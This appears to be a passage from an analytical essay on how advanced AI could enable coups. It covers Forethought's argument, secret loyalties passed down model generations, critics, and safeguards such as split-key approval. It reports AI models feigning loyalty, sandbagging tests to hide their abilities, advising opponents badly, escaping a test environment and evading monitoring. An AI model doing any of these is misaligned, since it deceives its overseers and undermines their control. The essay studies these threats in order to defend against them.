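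This answers the complaint about exclusion better than the complaint about power. Both companies can still refuse an applicant without an outside review, and only their own staff and a few evaluators can see whether they apply their rules consistently. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could select users, publish its reasons and hear appeals without loosening the restrictions on dangerous requests. In December, Anthropic was still selecting users itself, with the US government involved only at the top level.

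## The argument that one group could take exclusive control

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their most capable models, but neither company is far ahead of the other. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if a small group, or even one person, controlled AI far more capable than anything their opponents could use, they could seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

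1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and workers, and those others can refuse.
2. AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots could replace these people.
3. A few people could control that AI.
4. Those few could therefore seize power without the cooperation that earlier attempts needed.

The argument concerns systems much more capable than those of 2025. It does not assume that only one developer has such systems, although the authors think a coup would be much more likely if only one did. It also does not assume that the AI is truly obedient. A leader could stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and later lose power to it.

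### How a minority can take over a country

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes military and executive coups. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually removes the limits that courts and the legislature place on him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela.

His account of military coups follows *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince each soldier that the others already support the coup. They might seize a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and rely on nobody daring to disagree. A tenth of the army can succeed this way, even if most of the rest would prefer the old government.

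Plotters therefore need active help from a few people and inaction from the rest. In the United States they would struggle to find even those few, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Robots could replace those few people. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

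It is less clear that human soldiers would stay passive. A soldier who sees another battalion join a coup may conclude that his own colleagues will join too, but seeing robots obey one man gives him no evidence about what his colleagues will do. Forethought describes how plotters could get around this by hacking an AI system that advises officers and using it to tell all of them at once that the coup has wide support.

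The new rulers then have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because much of society was dissatisfied with it. AI workers could make such resistance useless. Forethought estimates that if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as long as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends entirely on AI reaching that efficiency, and it covers only mental work, so robots would have to do the physical work.

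### Three routes to control

The simplest route to exclusive control is AI that openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines a government rushing to buy robot soldiers because of a foreign threat. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson believes current US law might allow robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. A better rule is hard to write because a head of state has real authority over the army, and few generals would trust a robot to judge a constitutional dispute.

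An AI system could also be secretly loyal to a person or group. Forethought thinks this would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. The system could give that executive's opponents bad advice, or deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate its abilities. An auditor might well miss such a loyalty, since detection rates stayed low in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* even for a much simpler one.

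The third route, exclusive access, could work even if no army or ministry relied on AI. A group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to design weapons, break into other people's systems or plan a political campaign. Forethought expects fewer projects to have the most advanced models, because fewer companies will be able to afford them and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. It also expects access to narrow within each project, because AI may replace the researchers who now use the best models every day, leaving only a few executives with access.

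### How a loyalty could pass from one model to the next

Forethought describes how someone could plant a hidden loyalty in a model several generations before the one an army buys. Even a careful inspection before the purchase might then come too late.

1. The head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that openly obey him.
2. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
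3. That generation helps to build the one after it and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces buy systems that a loyal generation designed.
5. He orders those systems to seize power.

Thompson's compiler spread its backdoor in a similar way, but it inserted an exact copy each time. Training is much less precise, so a loyalty could weaken or change from one generation to the next. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiment, only a simple preference passed from one model to another.

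The first step matters most because it removes the people who could object. According to Forethought, planting a loyalty in a leading model in 2025 took so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed. If AI did all the work, the only record of the order to plant a loyalty might be in a log that nobody reads.

### Who could hold such control

The table compares five possible holders.

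| Possible holder | Access now | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Authority over staff, training and computing power | Staff who comply or AI that replaces them, a large lead over rivals, and armed force |
| Head of state | Command of the armed forces and legal power over companies | Control of a leading model, and soldiers or robots that obey illegal orders |
| Foreign state | No legitimate access, but spies and hackers who may get in | Stolen weights and enough chips to run them, or a planted loyalty that lasts |
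| Rogue employee | Depends on the job, but may include weights or training data | A way around approvals and logs, and computing power or a loyalty that spreads |
| An AI system itself | The tools and permissions it gets for its work | A goal that leads it to seek power, and a way to escape monitoring and keep running |

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to an unreleased model and gradually uses it for personal ends. Getting that access would be easy today, since a developer's own staff already use models without the public safeguards. But the executive has no army, and a head of state who has one depends on companies for the AI. A single government AI project would put the army and the AI under one person, which is why Forethought opposes such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

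A rogue employee or a foreign state starts from a much weaker position. An employee changed Grok's instructions in February 2025, altering a widely used product, but xAI could reverse the change once users noticed it. An AI system would have the different advantage of not needing to win anyone's loyalty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers, but this did not establish that AI systems can keep control of machines after people try to shut them down.

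### How far the premises hold today

Some of the best evidence that AI could replace the people who build it comes from Anthropic. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they need outside confirmation. People also supervised the work Claude led, and a supervisor can still notice an order to build a secret loyalty into a model. The danger Forethought describes begins when AI leads nearly all the work and nobody checks it.

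Armed forces still consist mainly of people, so an AI loyal to one group, whether openly or secretly, would not give that group an army today. Exclusive access is the more immediate concern. A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that models like Claude Mythos reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's digital systems at a critical moment. It also predicts that rivals, and eventually open models, will catch up quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra only five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If rivals do catch up, more small groups could cause disruption, but none would have exclusive control.

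A lead of a few months could still become decisive if progress accelerated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose two developers follow the same growth path, with one six months ahead. If the output of their AI doubles once a year, the leader always has about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead gives it 64 times as much.

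Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate that much. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, acknowledges that a feedback loop in AI research might never start, or might fizzle out and let rivals catch up. Commercial competition could also keep publicly available models nearly as capable as the best ones.

AI developers also depend on other companies for chips, data centres and electricity. If the head of a developer tried to seize power, its suppliers or the government could cut these off. In Forethought's scenario, the company has already built factories and an army of robots by the time the government tries to break it up. Investment on that scale would be hard to hide, though officials might not recognise it as a threat. Dependence on suppliers is a much weaker obstacle for a head of state, who could order troops to guard the power stations.

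*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at 10%. This figure is a judgement, because no comparable event has ever happened.

### Critics and replies

The most substantial published criticism is in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The summary says that preventing such coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter replied that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be good news because it could prevent an AI takeover.

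Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human coup would destroy 10% of it. If the probability of an AI takeover without a coup is *p*, the expected loss without a coup is *p* × 100%. The loss from a coup that was certain to prevent an AI takeover would be 10%, so the coup would be better whenever *p* was above 10%. Many people who study AI risk put *p* higher than that.

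The calculation assumes that a human coup is equally likely whether or not AI would otherwise have taken over. A reply in the same discussion argues that this is wrong, because someone who uses AI to stage a coup has to trust it with enormous power and can't ask many people to watch it, since most people oppose the coup. A disloyal AI could easily take over at that point. Successful human coups would therefore happen mostly where the AI was controllable anyway, so they would mainly replace good outcomes.

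One participant also doubted that a coup would greatly reduce the remaining risk of an AI takeover, because a disloyal AI might find it useful to leave a human leader in place for a while. A coup in one country might not end an international race either. These objections make it hard to defend a human takeover as insurance against an AI takeover. The participants agreed that it matters how each measure against coups affects the risk from AI itself. Audits for hidden objectives, for example, could reduce both risks.

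Another commenter worried that leaders who take the danger seriously might use it as a reason to put their own allies in charge of AI companies, or to race harder against China. Forethought's proposals divide control among several parties, partly to prevent this, but a government could accept the warning and ignore the proposals.

A small group might also gain control without a coup, so watching for one could miss it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and most people grow richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads. Nobody in this scenario has to break a law or give an order that an AI system would recognise as part of a coup.

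### Promises, contracts and laws

Forethought wants developers to publish rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup or planting a secret loyalty. Anthropic partly did this in January 2026, when it published a constitution for Claude that rules out helping any group seize illegitimate, extreme power. The company can rewrite this promise. In May 2025, it narrowed its own standard for protection against insiders in the same month that it first had to meet that standard.

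Such rules also do nothing if executives can use a version of the model without them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum suggested that developers stop making unrestricted models. Someone replied that this was plausible and proposed making them only for particular tests and then deleting the weights. A complete ban on planting loyalties would make audits harder to develop, because researchers need test models with planted loyalties. Forethought suggests allowing such work, recording it and checking later whether it was part of the person's job.

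A contract is harder to change than a company's own rules, and Forethought points out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. It can still put a lot of pressure on the supplier, as the dispute over Claude Gov shows. Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI can't give anyone control of every system. This is sensible, but it makes it easier for a government to choose the supplier with the fewest restrictions.

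Employees who see an abuse need protection if they report it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a report that an executive is gathering too much power might not qualify. Whistleblower protection also becomes less useful as AI replaces staff. Forethought therefore proposes that AI systems should alert independent bodies if someone asks them for help with a coup. These systems would sometimes raise false alarms, and whoever trains them could leave out this behavior.

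Outside audits depend largely on companies' voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it, which makes it a particularly weak check on a president. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on agreements with the companies they examine.

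An audit for secret loyalties would have to examine more than internal controls. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the code that produced it and the full history of changes to that code. Even a thorough audit may come too late if the company can use a new model internally for months before anyone examines it.

### When everyone who approves has the same boss

Multi-party authorisation protects a model from one dishonest employee, but it gives little protection from someone who can instruct all the approvers. If a change to the weights needs approval from three of five engineers, a chief executive who can dismiss all five can probably get it. Requiring nine of ten would hardly help if all ten worked for him. He could also replace them with AI systems that approve whatever he wants.

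The keyholders therefore have to answer to different organisations. With five keys and three required signatures, no organisation should hold more than two keys. The company might hold two, while its auditor, a government agency and a legislative committee hold one each. The company could then neither approve a change alone nor block one that the other three wanted. The outsiders would need enough expertise to understand what they were signing, and the approval software would have to be impossible for anyone at the company to bypass.

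A head of state presents the same problem on a larger scale, because several ministries may take orders from that one person. Forethought suggests requiring several senior officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons and letting a court veto those orders. Alternatively, each officer could command only a small group of robots, so a leader would still need many people to cooperate. Both methods slow down decisions, and a government could suspend them during a war.

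Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that other powerful people would resist the removal of rules that protect them, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to support limits now, because nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power. This argument weakens as soon as one of them gains a clear lead.

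### Sharing access and the risk of misuse

If rivals and several branches of government had equally capable AI, one group would find it much harder to overpower the others. But each additional organisation with access to a dangerous model is another possible source of misuse. Suppose each has a 1% chance of misusing the model or letting a criminal use it, independently of the others. With ten organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. With a hundred, it is about 63%.

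How much exclusive control matters depends on the ability. A terrorist with a new biological weapon could kill many people even if everyone else had the same AI, but a politician with an excellent AI strategist has little advantage if his opponents have one too. Forethought therefore recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, giving cyber abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and limiting military abilities to a few government bodies that monitor one another. It considers control by a single holder the worst arrangement for any of these abilities.

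This is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the person it is meant to restrain can't cancel it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for every customer, and a chief executive preparing to seize power could likewise cut off the legislators and auditors using his company's model to watch him. The legislators and auditors would be safer with a rival developer's model or their own copy of the weights, although each extra copy gives thieves another target.
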